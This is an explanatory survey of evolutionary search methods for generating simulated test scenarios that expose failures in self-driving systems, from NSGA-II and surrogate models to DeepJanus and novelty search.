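# Evolutionary Test Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems and Archives of Varied Failures

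## How driving systems are tested in simulation

Evolutionary test generation is a method for finding faults in the software that drives a car. An evolutionary algorithm creates situations in a driving simulator and selects those in which the car comes closest to crashing or leaving its lane. It copies and alters these to create the next set of situations, and repeats the process over many rounds. On its own, this search tends to return many versions of the same failure, so since 2021 some tools have kept an archive that stores only the worst case found for each kind of road or driving.

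### Two driving systems

A driving system is the software that steers a car. It can be a single neural network or a large program with many parts, and researchers have used test generators on both kinds.

The usual small example is DAVE-2, a design from the chip maker NVIDIA. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a convolutional network (a neural network suited to images) to turn the picture from one front camera directly into a steering command. They recorded about 72 hours of human driving along with the driver's steering, and adjusted the network's roughly 250,000 parameters until its commands came close to the driver's. Good driving rarely shows a car returning to the middle of the lane from the edge, so they added images shifted sideways or rotated, each paired with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds.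 Because nobody programmed the network to find lane markings or road edges, an engineer cannot read the code to see which roads it will handle badly, and has to try it on roads.

Researchers who test this design train their own copy. In *DeepHyperion*, Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues (2021) trained theirs on images from a simulator, with the simulator's autopilot in place of the human driver. The autopilot can compute the best steering angle from the exact geometry of the road. The copy's only task is lane keeping, which means following the right-hand lane to the end of the road.

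Apollo, an open-source system from the Chinese company Baidu, is a full stack, meaning it covers everything from sensing to braking. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes its modules. Perception and localization modules work out what is around the car and where the car is. A prediction module estimates how the surroundings will change in the next moments, a planning module uses all this to compute a path and speed, and a control module turns the plan into steering and braking. In version 9.0, according to *Moving Forward* (2024), perception covers obstacles, lanes and traffic lights, and several neural networks predict trajectories. An error in any of these modules may cause a collision. If perception misses a pedestrian, even a faultless planner will drive into them. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving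 Systems* (2024) notes that Baidu has run Apollo in taxis without human drivers in several cities.

### One test, from road to verdict

A simulator is a program that computes how a car moves and what its sensors would pick up. It runs in a closed loop with the driving system. The simulator renders a camera image, the driving system outputs a steering command, and the simulator moves the car and renders the next image from the new position. The loop matters because errors add up. A slightly late turn puts the car nearer the edge of the road, where the next image looks less like the training data, and the next command may be worse. The car that the driving system controls is called the ego vehicle. The scenario is everything the simulator needs for one test, including the road, the weather and the other road users.

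Lane-keeping tests use deliberately simple scenarios. Zohdinasab and colleagues use a two-lane asphalt road through grass on a clear day, with no traffic, so only the shape of the road varies. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure for a contest between test generators. Each generator supplies a list of points on a map 200 metres square. The contest software draws a smooth curve through the points, with the first as the start and the last as the destination. It rejects roads that cross themselves, turn too sharply or run off the map. The ego vehicle then drives each valid road in the BeamNG.tech simulator.

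The oracle is the rule that decides whether a run counts as a misbehaviour, so a count of failures means little without knowing which oracle was used. In the contest, the oracle measures the fraction of the car that lies outside the lane and reports a failure above a set tolerance. The organisers set the tolerance at 0.1 for a DAVE-2 network driving at up to 25 km/h, and at 0.85 for the simulator's own driving agent at up to 70 km/h. A car two metres wide, driving parallel to the lane line, would fail under the first tolerance with a little over 20 centimetres across the line, but under the second only with more than 1.7 metres across. Bojarski and colleagues used a different rule when they tested DAVE-2 in simulation before taking it onto the road. They counted a human intervention whenever the car was more than one metre from the lane centre.

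Scenarios for testing a full driving stack specify far more details. In *Drivora*, Cheng, Briand and Zhou (2026) describe a test framework for CARLA, which they call the most widely adopted simulator for evaluating driving systems. Their scenario format lists the ego vehicle's route and start time; a path and start time for every other car and pedestrian; the position of each obstacle; the town and the part of it in use; cloud, rain, wind, fog and sun; and how many seconds each traffic light stays green, yellow and red. A test generator may change any of these. The oracle also checks for more kinds of failure. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) covers four kinds of violation: collision, running a red light, leaving the lane, and getting stuck. Getting stuck is a failure even though the vehicle hits nothing. In one run shown in *Drivora*, a driving system stood still for a long time because it had mistaken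 a speed-limit sign for a stop sign.

### Why rare failures take so long to find

Testing a driving system on real roads is slow because crashes are rare. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) gives the averages for US drivers as one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles and one fatal crash every 100 million. Google's cars had covered 1.9 million miles at the time. Over that distance, an average human driver would have about four reported crashes and roughly a 2% chance of a fatal one, so even a crash-free record would have been almost no evidence about the rate of fatal crashes. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, put the distance needed to validate a car at human level at hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Developers also keep changing the software, and miles driven by an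 old version are weak evidence about the new one.

Liu and Feng argue more generally that ordinary driving data contain very little information about rare events, and they prove a version of this for training neural networks. Suppose only one sample in a million bears on safety and the rest contribute nothing on average. Then, under an independence assumption, the training gradient has at least a million times as much variance when it is estimated from all samples as when it is estimated from only the relevant ones.

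Simulation removes the danger of testing, but failures are still rare if an engineer draws scenarios at random. The lane-keeping simulations of Zohdinasab and colleagues take several minutes each. At three minutes each, 200 fit in a ten-hour session. If one random road in a thousand makes the car leave its lane, the chance of seeing at least one failure in that session is about 18%. Random drawing also makes no use of earlier results, so a road on which the car nearly left its lane has no more influence on the next draw than one it drove with ease.

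Driving systems still fail in unusual situations. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Seven of them did so on 18 May alone. In November, the company filed a further recall over closed freeway lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) compared seven driving models in CARLA on familiar situations and on altered versions of them at the same places. On the altered versions, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% relative to its level on the familiar ones.

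### The evolutionary loop

An evolutionary search uses the near misses. For that it needs a number that separates a comfortable run from a narrow one, since an oracle's yes or no gives the same answer for both. This number is the fitness. For lane keeping, Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, and after them Zohdinasab and colleagues, compute

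$$f = \min_{t}\left(\frac{w}{2} - d(t)\right)$$

where $w$ is the width of the lane, $d(t)$ is the distance of the car's centre of mass from the lane centre at time $t$, and the minimum runs over the whole drive. In a lane 4 metres wide, a car at the lane centre has a value of 2. With its centre exactly on the margin the value is 0, and half a metre beyond the margin it is −0.5. Only the worst moment counts. A car that stays within 30 centimetres of the centre for a whole kilometre and then swings out to 1.6 metres in one bend gets 0.4. Lower is closer to failure, so the search minimises $f$.

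The fitness treats the car as a point, so it may not match an oracle that measures what fraction of the car is outside the lane. The two-metre-wide car from before reaches the 0.1 tolerance at a fitness of 0.8 and the 0.85 tolerance only at −0.7. The fitness can still guide the search, because a lower value still means a worse drive, but the sign of $f$ does not reliably show whether the contest would count the drive as a failure. Tests with traffic need a different fitness. When the aim is a collision, Cheng and colleagues suggest the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and any other vehicle during the run.

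*AmbieGen tool at the SBST 2022 Tool Competition* (Humeniuk, Antoniol and Khomh, 2022) describes a road generator, AmbieGen, that illustrates each step of the short testing loop. AmbieGen stores a road as a row of segments, each either a straight 5 to 50 metres long or a left or right turn of 5 to 85 degrees. For example, a road might be 15 metres straight, then three right turns of 60, 60 and 75 degrees, then 5 metres straight.

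The search starts from an initial population, here 100 roads with random values. The algorithm computes the fitness of every road and then selects parents, giving roads with better fitness a higher chance. It often uses a tournament, in which it draws two roads and takes the better one.

New roads come from crossover and mutation. Crossover cuts two parent roads at a point and swaps the ends, so that one child has, for example, the first two segments of one parent and the remaining segments of the other. Mutation makes a small random change to a single road. AmbieGen either swaps two segments or changes a value in one segment, such as the angle of a turn from 60 to 80 degrees. Zohdinasab and colleagues use only mutation, slightly moving the points that define the road and repeating this until the result is valid.

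The algorithm evaluates the children, keeps the best candidates it has, and repeats the process for a set number of rounds, called generations, or a set number of hours. AmbieGen runs for 75 generations of 100 roads, or about 7,500 evaluations. At three minutes each in a full simulator, these would take more than two weeks. Humeniuk and colleagues avoid this by scoring roads with a few equations for a simplified car and sending only the final roads to the simulator. Zohdinasab and colleagues simulate every road and stop after ten hours.

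Since chance enters at nearly every step, the same search gives a different result each time. Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms*, give the example of a random tester that finds its first failure after 24 tests, then after 2, then after 274. The mean is 100, which describes none of the three. They ask researchers to repeat each search many times and to compare it with random search at the very least, since an easy problem makes any algorithm look good. Half of the studies in their survey had relied on a single run. Experiments on driving systems now commonly report two statistics:

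- The Mann-Whitney U-test ranks the runs of two tools together and gives a p-value, the probability of a difference in ranks at least this large if the tools were in fact equally good.
- The Vargha-Delaney effect size, written $\hat{A}_{12}$, is the probability that a run of the first tool beats a run of the second, with ties counting half, so 0.5 means no difference and 1 means the first tool always wins.

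Repeating a ten-hour search ten times takes 100 hours of simulation for one setting of one tool. Zohdinasab and colleagues ran ten repetitions, and a sample of that size can reliably show only fairly large differences.

### Why the failures should differ

Suppose a lane-keeping network cuts the corner on every sharp left turn that follows a long straight. A search that finds one such road will breed new roads from it, because it scores very well on fitness. The new roads inherit the straight and the turn, so most of them also fail and are bred from in the next round. After ten hours, the engineer has ten failing roads that all expose the same fault. Ten roads that fail for different reasons would have taken the same simulation time, but they would have given the engineer ten faults to repair and shown that the network is much worse than the first set suggests.

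Riccio and Tonella found in preliminary experiments that their search covered only a tiny part of the space they wanted to map unless the fitness function rewarded distance from what the search had already found. Humeniuk and colleagues likewise report that a search produces many similar tests when diversity is not an explicit goal. The problem also arises in traffic scenarios. *Dynasto* (2026), which generates scenarios with an adversary vehicle, groups its failures after the search and discards near-duplicates. A typical pair of near-duplicates would be two runs in which another car cuts in ahead of the ego vehicle with slightly different sideways offsets.

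Repeated failures from the same cause have some value. *Bug2Scenario* produces them deliberately by starting from one known failure and varying the conditions while trying to preserve the cause. This should help an engineer check that a repair covers more than the recorded case. But the method needs evidence about the cause, from logs, manual inspection or a language model's explanation. A search that has just produced 200 failing roads has no such evidence, so it cannot count distinct faults and must use measurable features instead, such as how sharply the roads turn or how unsteadily the car steered on them. Failures that are far apart on these measures may still come from one defect, and neighbouring failures may have separate causes. The feature maps of the later tools, and MAP-Elites, the algorithm that fills them, depend on this not happening too often.

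## Early searches for collisions and lane departures, up to 2020

Engineers used evolutionary search to generate driving scenarios long before the archives of 2021. In 2004, Joachim Wegener of the carmaker DaimlerChrysler and Oliver Bühler tested automatic parking software this way. In *Evaluation of Different Fitness Functions for the Evolutionary Testing*, they ran the software in each generated scenario and calculated the scenario's fitness from the quality of the manoeuvre. Their companion paper, *Automatic Testing of an Autonomous Parking System Using Evolutionary Computation* (2004), compared two measures of that quality, one based on distance and the other on area. The search converged faster with the area measure, so the choice of fitness function alone can change how many simulations a search needs.

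### Several kinds of danger at once

One fitness value may be enough for a parking manoeuvre, but an encounter with a pedestrian can be dangerous in several ways. In *Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks* (2016), Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues therefore searched with three fitness functions at once. They tested PeVi, an industrial system that warns drivers of people and animals ahead when darkness or bad weather makes them hard to see. PeVi should give a red alert when a pedestrian is in the most dangerous area, a rectangle that reaches 60 to 168 metres ahead, depending on the car's speed.

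Each scenario consisted of five numbers: the speed of the car, the speed and heading of one pedestrian, and the two coordinates of the pedestrian's starting point. Road and weather stayed fixed during a search, because the simulator, PreScan, let a program change only the moving objects. The search tried to make three values as small as possible:

- the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian
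- the smallest distance between the pedestrian and the red-alert area
- the smallest time to collision, meaning the time until impact if both kept their current speed and path

None of these values depends on PeVi's output, because PeVi only issues warnings and both the car and the pedestrian moved at constant speed. The search therefore found dangerous encounters whether or not PeVi detected the pedestrian.

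Adding the three values into one score would require an exchange rate between metres and seconds. Pareto dominance avoids this. Scenario $p$ dominates scenario $p'$ if it is at least as good on every fitness function and strictly better on at least one:

$$F_i(p) \le F_i(p') \ \text{for every } i, \quad F_i(p) < F_i(p') \ \text{for at least one } i$$

Suppose the car comes within 2 metres of the pedestrian in scenario A, 3 metres in B and 4 metres in C, with times to collision of 1.5, 1 and 2 seconds respectively. A and B both dominate C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is closer in distance and B in time. Scenarios that no other scenario dominates form the Pareto front, which here consists of A and B.

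NSGA-II, the second version of the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm, builds an evolutionary search on this relation. With a population of ten, as in the PeVi experiments, one generation runs as follows:

1. The algorithm simulates the ten new scenarios and computes their three fitness values.
2. It pools them with the ten best scenarios from the previous generation.
3. It sorts the pool into ranks. Scenarios that nothing dominates get rank one. The algorithm sets them aside, and those that nothing in the remainder dominates get rank two, and so on.
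4. It keeps the ten best, starting with rank one. If only part of a rank fits, it takes the scenarios with the largest crowding distance, a measure of how far a scenario's fitness values lie from those of its neighbours in the same rank.
5. It selects parents from these ten by tournament and produces ten children by crossover and mutation.

Crowding distance spreads scenarios across fitness values, which keeps the Pareto front from converging on one combination. However, two encounters with different distances and times to collision may still expose the same fault, a problem that later tools with archives try to avoid.

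### Predicting a simulation instead of running it

A PeVi simulation took two minutes on average, so a 150-minute search could run about 75 simulations, or seven and a half generations. To get further in the same time, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues used surrogate models, which are fast predictors of a simulation's outcome. They simulated 1,000 scenarios spread across the input space and trained a neural network for each fitness function. On scenarios outside the training data, the networks explained 99% of the variance in the distance to the car, 84% in the distance to the red-alert area and 89% in the time to collision.

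Their version of the algorithm, NSGAII-SM, attaches a margin of error to each prediction, wide enough to contain the true value 95% of the time. If a network predicts a distance of 3 metres with a margin of half a metre, the optimistic value is 2.5 and the pessimistic value 3.5. The algorithm first ranks the pool using optimistic values for scenarios it has not simulated. If a simulated scenario still ranks first, it becomes a parent of the next generation, because the others would probably rank lower even if their true values were as good as the optimistic ones. Otherwise, the algorithm simulates the child with the best pessimistic values, replaces the prediction with the true result, and ranks the pool again. Once it has ten parents, it discards the remaining children without simulating them. Because every parent has a true fitness value, a bad prediction can make the algorithm discard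 a good scenario but cannot make it select a harmless one.

NSGAII-SM reduced the number of simulations per generation modestly, from ten to 7.9, which gives about nine and a half generations in 150 minutes. These figures exclude the 1,000 simulations used as training data, which take 33 hours at two minutes each. Running them makes sense if engineers repeat the search many times. For PeVi, the networks should remain valid even when the software changes, since its warnings do not affect the fitness values. A surrogate for a system that steers or brakes would probably need new training data after such changes.

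Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran each algorithm 40 times and compared the Pareto fronts by hypervolume, the volume of fitness space that a front dominates, where larger is better. From 30 minutes onwards, NSGAII-SM was significantly better than random search. Its average was also higher than that of plain NSGA-II after 50 minutes, but this difference was not statistically significant. They attributed this to the small number of runs, but 40 runs would usually be enough to reveal a medium-sized effect, so any average gain from the surrogate models was probably small. The evidence for a benefit is stronger in the worst runs. Plain NSGA-II's worst run ended with a much lower hypervolume than NSGAII-SM's, which matters because an engineer will often have time for only one run.

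Both algorithms produced scenarios in which PeVi missed a pedestrian in the red-alert area or detected them just before the collision. An expert at the partner company confirmed that manual testing had not found these cases.

### Decision trees that narrow the search

The same group then tested an automated emergency braking system, which acts on what it detects. In *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018) let the search vary the surroundings as well as the moving objects. A scenario had nine variables: precipitation, fog, visibility and road shape, plus the same five numbers for the car and the pedestrian. The four variables for the surroundings alone allow 11,242 combinations, and each simulation took 1.2 minutes on average.

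The oracle marked a scenario as critical if the pedestrian came within 50 centimetres of the camera's field of view, the system was more than 50% certain that it had detected a pedestrian, and the car still hit them at more than 30 km/h. These three quantities served as the fitness functions, so the system's response now guided the search.

NSGA-II can get stuck in one part of such a large space. The new algorithm, NSGAII-DT, uses decision trees to choose where to search. A decision tree splits labelled examples by one condition after another to make each group as uniform as possible. One early tree started from 1,200 simulated scenarios, of which 21% were critical. Only 2% were critical on straight roads, ramps and the tightest curves, against 41% on curves with a radius of 10 to 40 metres. On those curves, requiring a pedestrian speed of at least 7.2 km/h raised the share to 51%, and also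 limiting the pedestrian's heading raised it to 69%. The region that meets all these conditions covers a quarter of the input space.

NSGAII-DT alternates between searching and building trees:

1. It runs NSGA-II for five generations, at first over the whole input space.
2. It labels every scenario simulated so far as critical or not critical, and builds a decision tree from them all.
3. It takes each group in which more than half of the scenarios are critical as a critical region.
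4. It runs NSGA-II for five more generations inside each critical region, starting from the scenarios already there and keeping the children within the region's limits. It leaves out regions where at least 95% are critical, because there is little more to learn about them.
5. It builds a new tree from all the results and continues until time runs out.

The trees need no extra simulations because they reuse results that NSGA-II already had to compute. A 24-hour run produced five to seven trees. The critical regions shrank from an average of 17.2% of the input space in the first trees to 3.5% in the last, while the share of critical scenarios that the trees classified correctly rose from 50% to 89%. These percentages come from the same scenarios that the algorithm used to build the trees, so they do not measure how well a tree would predict new results.

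Over 15 runs of 24 hours, NSGAII-DT found 731 distinct critical scenarios, 78% more than the 411 that plain NSGA-II found. Two scenarios counted as distinct if they differed in one environment setting, or by a clear margin in one of the other variables. The same collision in light grey fog and in silver fog therefore counts twice, so the 731 scenarios may come from far fewer faults.

The higher number also comes with less coverage, because NSGAII-DT concentrates its simulations where it has already found many failures. In the early tree, the group with 2% critical scenarios still contained about 13 of them. The search would ignore that group unless the boundaries changed in a later tree, even if those collisions had a different cause from the others.

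Engineers get a description of the conditions under which the system fails. One region of such conditions covered cars driving faster than about 36 km/h on curves with a radius of 15 to 40 metres while a pedestrian crossed slowly from one area. Three engineers at the partner company IEE, one of whom had worked on the research, discussed such regions in two meetings and found them easy to understand. On a curve, the pedestrian enters the camera's view late, so there is little time to brake. The engineers suggested a camera with a wider view, a second camera, or a warning telling the driver to slow down. The regions had also exposed an error in the system. Early decision trees had not marked curves as critical, which led Ben Abdessalem and colleagues to find a faulty time-to-collision output that had caused some collisions to count as harmless.

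### Failures caused by interacting functions

A car can crash even if each of its driving functions works as designed. In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, also from 2018, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues searched for such cases in SafeDrive, a self-driving system from IEE. SafeDrive combines cruise control, traffic sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking for other obstacles. All four can send commands to the brakes and throttle at once, and an integration component selects which command to carry out. If cruise control sends a command to accelerate behind a car while pedestrian protection sends one to brake, the wrong choice can kill someone. IEE's engineers had written two versions of the selection rules, SafeDrive1 and SafeDrive2, to prevent the conflicts they knew about.

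The search had to find violations of five requirements: hit no pedestrian, hit no car, stop at stop signs, obey speed limits and keep a safe distance. It set one objective for every combination of a requirement and a branch in the integration component's code. Each objective gives a score between 0 and 3 that falls in stages:

- Above 2, the run has not executed the branch.
- Above 1 and up to 2, it has executed the branch, but the integration component has not replaced the responsible function's command with a less safe one, such as weaker braking.
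- Above 0 and up to 1, the component has made such a replacement, but the car has still met the requirement.
- At 0, the car has violated the requirement.

Within each stage, a lower score means that the run came closer to the next.

This gives too many objectives for Pareto dominance to be much use. If scenarios scored independently and at random on $k$ objectives, the probability that one of any two would dominate the other would be $2 \cdot 2^{-k}$. That is 25% for three objectives and about one in 540 million for thirty, so nearly every scenario would be on the Pareto front. The search algorithm, FITEST, instead finds the scenario closest to meeting each open objective and breeds from those. When a scenario reaches 0 on an objective, it goes into an archive and the algorithm drops that objective. The population therefore shrinks as objectives are met, which reduces the number of simulations.

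Ben Abdessalem and colleagues compared these staged objectives with two simpler kinds. One aimed only to execute every branch, and the other also aimed to violate requirements but ignored unsafe replacements. Each kind had 20 runs of 12 hours on each version of SafeDrive. A violation counted as an interaction failure only if the responsible function met the requirement when it ran alone in the same scenario. These are the average numbers of failures per run:

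| Objectives | SafeDrive1 | SafeDrive2 |
|---|---|---|
| Branches, unsafe replacements and violations | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Branches and violations | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Branches only | 0.4 | 1.8 |

All runs executed every branch of the integration component, so tests can fully cover the decision rules and still miss most of the known failures. Most of the gain came from rewarding unsafe replacements. All three cases used the FITEST search algorithm, and the experiment had no random baseline, so it supports the objectives but gives little evidence about the algorithm. IEE's experts examined four of the failures, which they had not known about before. They agreed that interactions had caused the failures and found ways to change the rules to prevent them. Ul Haq, Shin and Briand later combined this kind of search with surrogate models in *Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted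 and Many-Objective Optimization*.

FITEST defines kinds of failure by requirements and branches of code, and its archive already holds one scenario for each kind. This works because the integration component consists of rules that an engineer can read. A neural network such as DAVE-2 has no comparable branches for its steering decisions, so a search for varied failures needs another way to tell them apart.

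### The road becomes the test

In the emergency braking study, the search chose from 14 kinds of road: a straight one, curves of eight radii and ramps of five heights. The shape of the road is the main challenge for a system whose only task is to stay in its lane, so researchers began to evolve road shapes.

In his master's thesis, *Evolutionary Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Müller (2018) borrowed procedural content generation from video games, whose developers use algorithms to lay out streets and race tracks. Each of his tests is a network of flat roads with one lane in each direction, and the car has to follow a set path through it. The genetic algorithm uses two crossover operators, join and merge, to combine networks, and it mutates a network by replacing a segment of road. Müller found that networks with intersections could reveal more failures than single roads.

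*Automatically Testing Self-Driving Cars with Search-based Procedural Content Generation* (Gambi, Mueller and Fraser, 2019) presents AsFault, a tool that evolves road networks using a single fitness value based on the car's distance from the lane centre. In tests with two driving systems, AsFault was more efficient than random testing and caused up to two times more lane departures, though many of these could have the same cause.

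Distance from the lane centre is also an imperfect fitness measure. Blattner, Birchler and colleagues (2024) argue in *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding* that it does not always indicate poor driving, because good drivers swing wide before a turn. A search guided by this measure may use up simulations on roads where the car is taking a sensible line.

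Crossover can also lose a failure, because failures often depend on a particular sequence of road segments and a cut in the wrong place breaks it. In 2021, *Preliminary Evaluation of Path-aware Crossover Operators for Search-Based Test Data Generation* proposed operators for AsFault that better preserve the link between road segments and the driving they cause. In early trials, these operators produced lane departures and caused more vision errors than AsFault's original operators.

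### How a list of points becomes a road

Riccio and Tonella's tool, DeepJanus, uses a simpler test in which the car drives along one road from start to end. The search stores each road as a list of control points along its centre line. Each road in the experiments had ten points. The first was at a fixed position, and each of the others was 25 metres from the previous one in a random direction.

A Catmull-Rom spline turns the points into a smooth curve. Joining them with straight lines would give a road with corners. The spline also passes through the points, but between two neighbours, $P_1$ and $P_2$, it bends according to the points on either side, $P_0$ and $P_3$. In its simplest form, the curve between $P_1$ and $P_2$ is

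$$q(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[2P_1 + (P_2 - P_0)\,t + (2P_0 - 5P_1 + 4P_2 - P_3)\,t^2 + (3P_1 - P_0 - 3P_2 + P_3)\,t^3\right]$$

where $t$ runs from 0 at $P_1$ to 1 at $P_2$. At $P_1$, the road points in the direction from $P_0$ to $P_2$. The next section of the curve starts from $P_2$ in the same direction in which this one ends, so there is no kink where they meet. DeepJanus then samples points along the curve, and the simulator builds the road surface from them.

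Each section depends on only four control points, so moving one point changes at most four sections of the road. A mutation can therefore alter one bend without disturbing another that already causes trouble. By contrast, with the encoding in *Using genetic algorithms for automating automated lane‐keeping system testing*, moving control points affects the geometry of the whole road.

Mutation can also produce a road that makes no sense as a test, so DeepJanus checks three conditions:

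- The start and end of the road are different points.
- The whole road lies within a square of fixed size.
- The road does not cross itself.

If a mutated road fails a check, DeepJanus repeats the mutation until it gets a valid road. The checks don't limit how sharply a road may turn, so DeepJanus can return bends sharper than any highway engineer would build. Riccio and Tonella used such bends to judge the driving system. Later contests between road generators added a limit on sharpness.

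### Pairs of roads on either side of a failure

AsFault searches for roads on which the car fails, whereas DeepJanus searches for the point at which failure begins. DeepJanus evolves pairs of similar roads, seeking pairs in which the car stays in its lane on one road and leaves it on the other. Riccio and Tonella call the set of such pairs the frontier of behaviours. They reason that a failing road that closely resembles one the car can handle is more likely to be a realistic test than a failing road found without that restriction.

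The search starts with roads that the car can drive. DeepJanus copies each one and mutates the copy to make a pair, then evolves the pairs with NSGA-II and two fitness functions. One of them brings a pair to the frontier. It uses the fitness $f$ from the lane-keeping tests, which is positive if the car's centre stays in the lane and negative if it leaves. For a pair with roads $m_1$ and $m_2$, the search minimises

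$$f_2 = \begin{cases} f(m_1)\cdot f(m_2) & \text{if the product is positive} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the car drives both roads safely, with values of 1.2 and 0.3. The product is 0.36, and the search can lower it by making either road harder. If the car fails on both, with values of −0.5 and −0.4, the product is also positive (0.2), and the search can lower it by making either road easier. A pair with one success and one failure has reached the frontier and scores −1, however far the car leaves its lane.

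The other fitness function rewards variety and similarity within the pair, and the search maximises it:

$$f_1 = \text{spars}(x, A) - k \cdot \text{dist}(m_1, m_2)$$

Here $\text{dist}(m_1, m_2)$ is the distance between the two roads of pair $x$, measured by how much editing would turn one sequence of points and angles into the other. The sparseness, $\text{spars}(x, A)$, is the distance from the pair to its nearest neighbour in the archive $A$. Riccio and Tonella set $k$ to 0.01 for roads, so $f_1$ gives much more weight to distance from known solutions than to similarity within the pair.

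Similarity matters more in deciding which pairs enter the archive. Only pairs on the frontier are eligible. If the nearest archived pair is more than 35 units away in road distance, DeepJanus adds the new pair. If it is closer, DeepJanus keeps whichever of the two pairs has the more similar roads. A higher threshold gives a smaller and more varied archive. To avoid getting stuck, the search also replaces up to two of its twelve pairs in each generation, choosing those that rank lowest by Pareto dominance. The new pairs are preferably generated from starting roads that have not yet led to a solution.

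DeepJanus thus had an archive that kept only one of several near-duplicates three years before the 2023 competitions. The archive has no named axes, so an engineer can see that two roads are more than 35 units apart but cannot tell from that distance whether one has sharper bends, more bends or a different order of bends.

### What the realism of failing roads reveals

Riccio and Tonella tested two lane-keeping networks with the same DAVE-2 design and training settings. They trained the poorly trained one on a single sine-shaped road and the well-trained one on that road plus 30 varied roads. They ran DeepJanus ten times on each network, with twelve pairs and 100 generations per run.

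Riccio and Tonella then checked whether the failing roads could plausibly exist. Guidelines for American highways recommend a curve radius of at least 47 feet (14.3 metres) at 15 miles per hour, the car's speed. They counted a road with a tighter bend as invalid. For the well-trained network, only one of 142 failing roads was valid, and the radius of its tightest bend was just 11 centimetres above the minimum. For the poorly trained network, 56 of 229 were valid, about a quarter.

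They concluded that the well-trained network fails almost only on unrealistic roads, while the poorly trained one has serious deficiencies on roads it should be able to handle. Counting failures would not have revealed this difference, since both networks fail on many roads. People who compared failing roads from the two networks mostly agreed with this conclusion. In 79 of 100 comparisons, both assessors found the road from the poorly trained network easier to drive, and in nine they both chose the other. The 100 comparisons seem to include ten attention checks with an obvious answer, so agreement on the real comparisons may be slightly lower.

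Another measure separated the networks less clearly. Riccio and Tonella calculated how far the frontier roads were from a straight road, expecting a better network to fail only at a greater distance. For the roads that the car could still drive, the average distance was 56.0 for the well-trained network and 52.9 for the poorly trained one, a significant difference. For the failing roads, the averages were 57.2 and 55.6, a difference that was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.09).

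Whether a road counts as realistic depends heavily on the rule for validity. The weaker network's training road follows $y = 10\sin(x/10)$ in metres, so its tightest bends have a radius of 10 metres. That road is invalid under the highway guideline, yet the simulator's autopilot drove on it to produce the training data. A car may therefore be able to drive on an invalid road, even though engineers should not build one. The rule also checks only the tightest bend, not whether a sequence of gentler bends is realistic.

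In the same study, Riccio and Tonella applied DeepJanus to networks that recognise handwritten digits and asked people to read the digits that the networks got wrong. People correctly read 69 of 90 such digits for a network with 99% accuracy on ordinary test images, and 82 of 90 for a network with 84% accuracy. Even the more accurate network failed mostly on valid digits, so high accuracy on ordinary tests does not ensure that the remaining failures are unrealistic. The lane keeper's result of one valid road in 142 is much more favourable, but the search had a limited budget and may have missed other valid failures.

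## Archives that keep the best of each kind, 2011 to 2020

DeepJanus rewards solutions for being far from those already in its archive. This idea comes from evolutionary robotics, a field in which researchers evolve robot bodies and the neural networks that control them. By 2015, work in that field had led to MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best candidate of each kind it finds.

### Rewarding difference alone

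In 2008, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed novelty search, an evolutionary algorithm without a fitness function. It prefers candidates whose behaviour differs most from what earlier candidates did. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, measure this difference as sparseness, the average distance from a candidate $x$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

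The neighbours $\mu_i$ come from the current population and from an archive of candidates that were highly novel when they first appeared. The user decides what counts as behaviour and how to measure distance. DeepJanus uses the simplest case, $k = 1$.

Lehman and Stanley tested the algorithm on simulated robots in two mazes. An ordinary search scored each robot by how close to the goal it finished. Novelty search ignored the goal and compared only where the robots finished. In the harder maze, some dead ends run close to the goal, so a robot stuck in one scores well, and its descendants have to score worse before they can get out. With up to 250,000 robots per run, the ordinary search solved this maze in 3 of 40 runs and novelty search in 39. Selecting parents at random solved it in 4, so selecting them by closeness to the goal was no better than chance here.

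Novelty search needed the maze's outer walls, however. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, robots could reach new places by wandering into open space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, against 2 for the ordinary search. A road generator that rewarded only novelty would have a similar problem, because a car can drive almost endlessly many new roads without trouble.

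### Competing only with neighbours

A search for varied failures therefore has to reward both difference and danger. Lehman and Stanley (2011) had the same problem with simulated jointed creatures in *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*. They wanted bodies that differed in height, mass and number of active joints, but a creature can be new in all three and still be unable to move.

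One solution is to use novelty and distance travelled as two objectives in a search like NSGA-II. Lehman and Stanley argue that such a search will mostly explore the body types best suited to travelling. If medium-sized creatures are the fastest, a tall, light creature that is excellent for its kind still does worse than an average medium-sized one.

Novelty search with local competition scores a creature by how many of its 15 nearest neighbours in body type travel less far, instead of by the distance it travels. A tall creature that travels farther than 14 of these neighbours scores 14, even if every medium-sized creature travels farther than it does.

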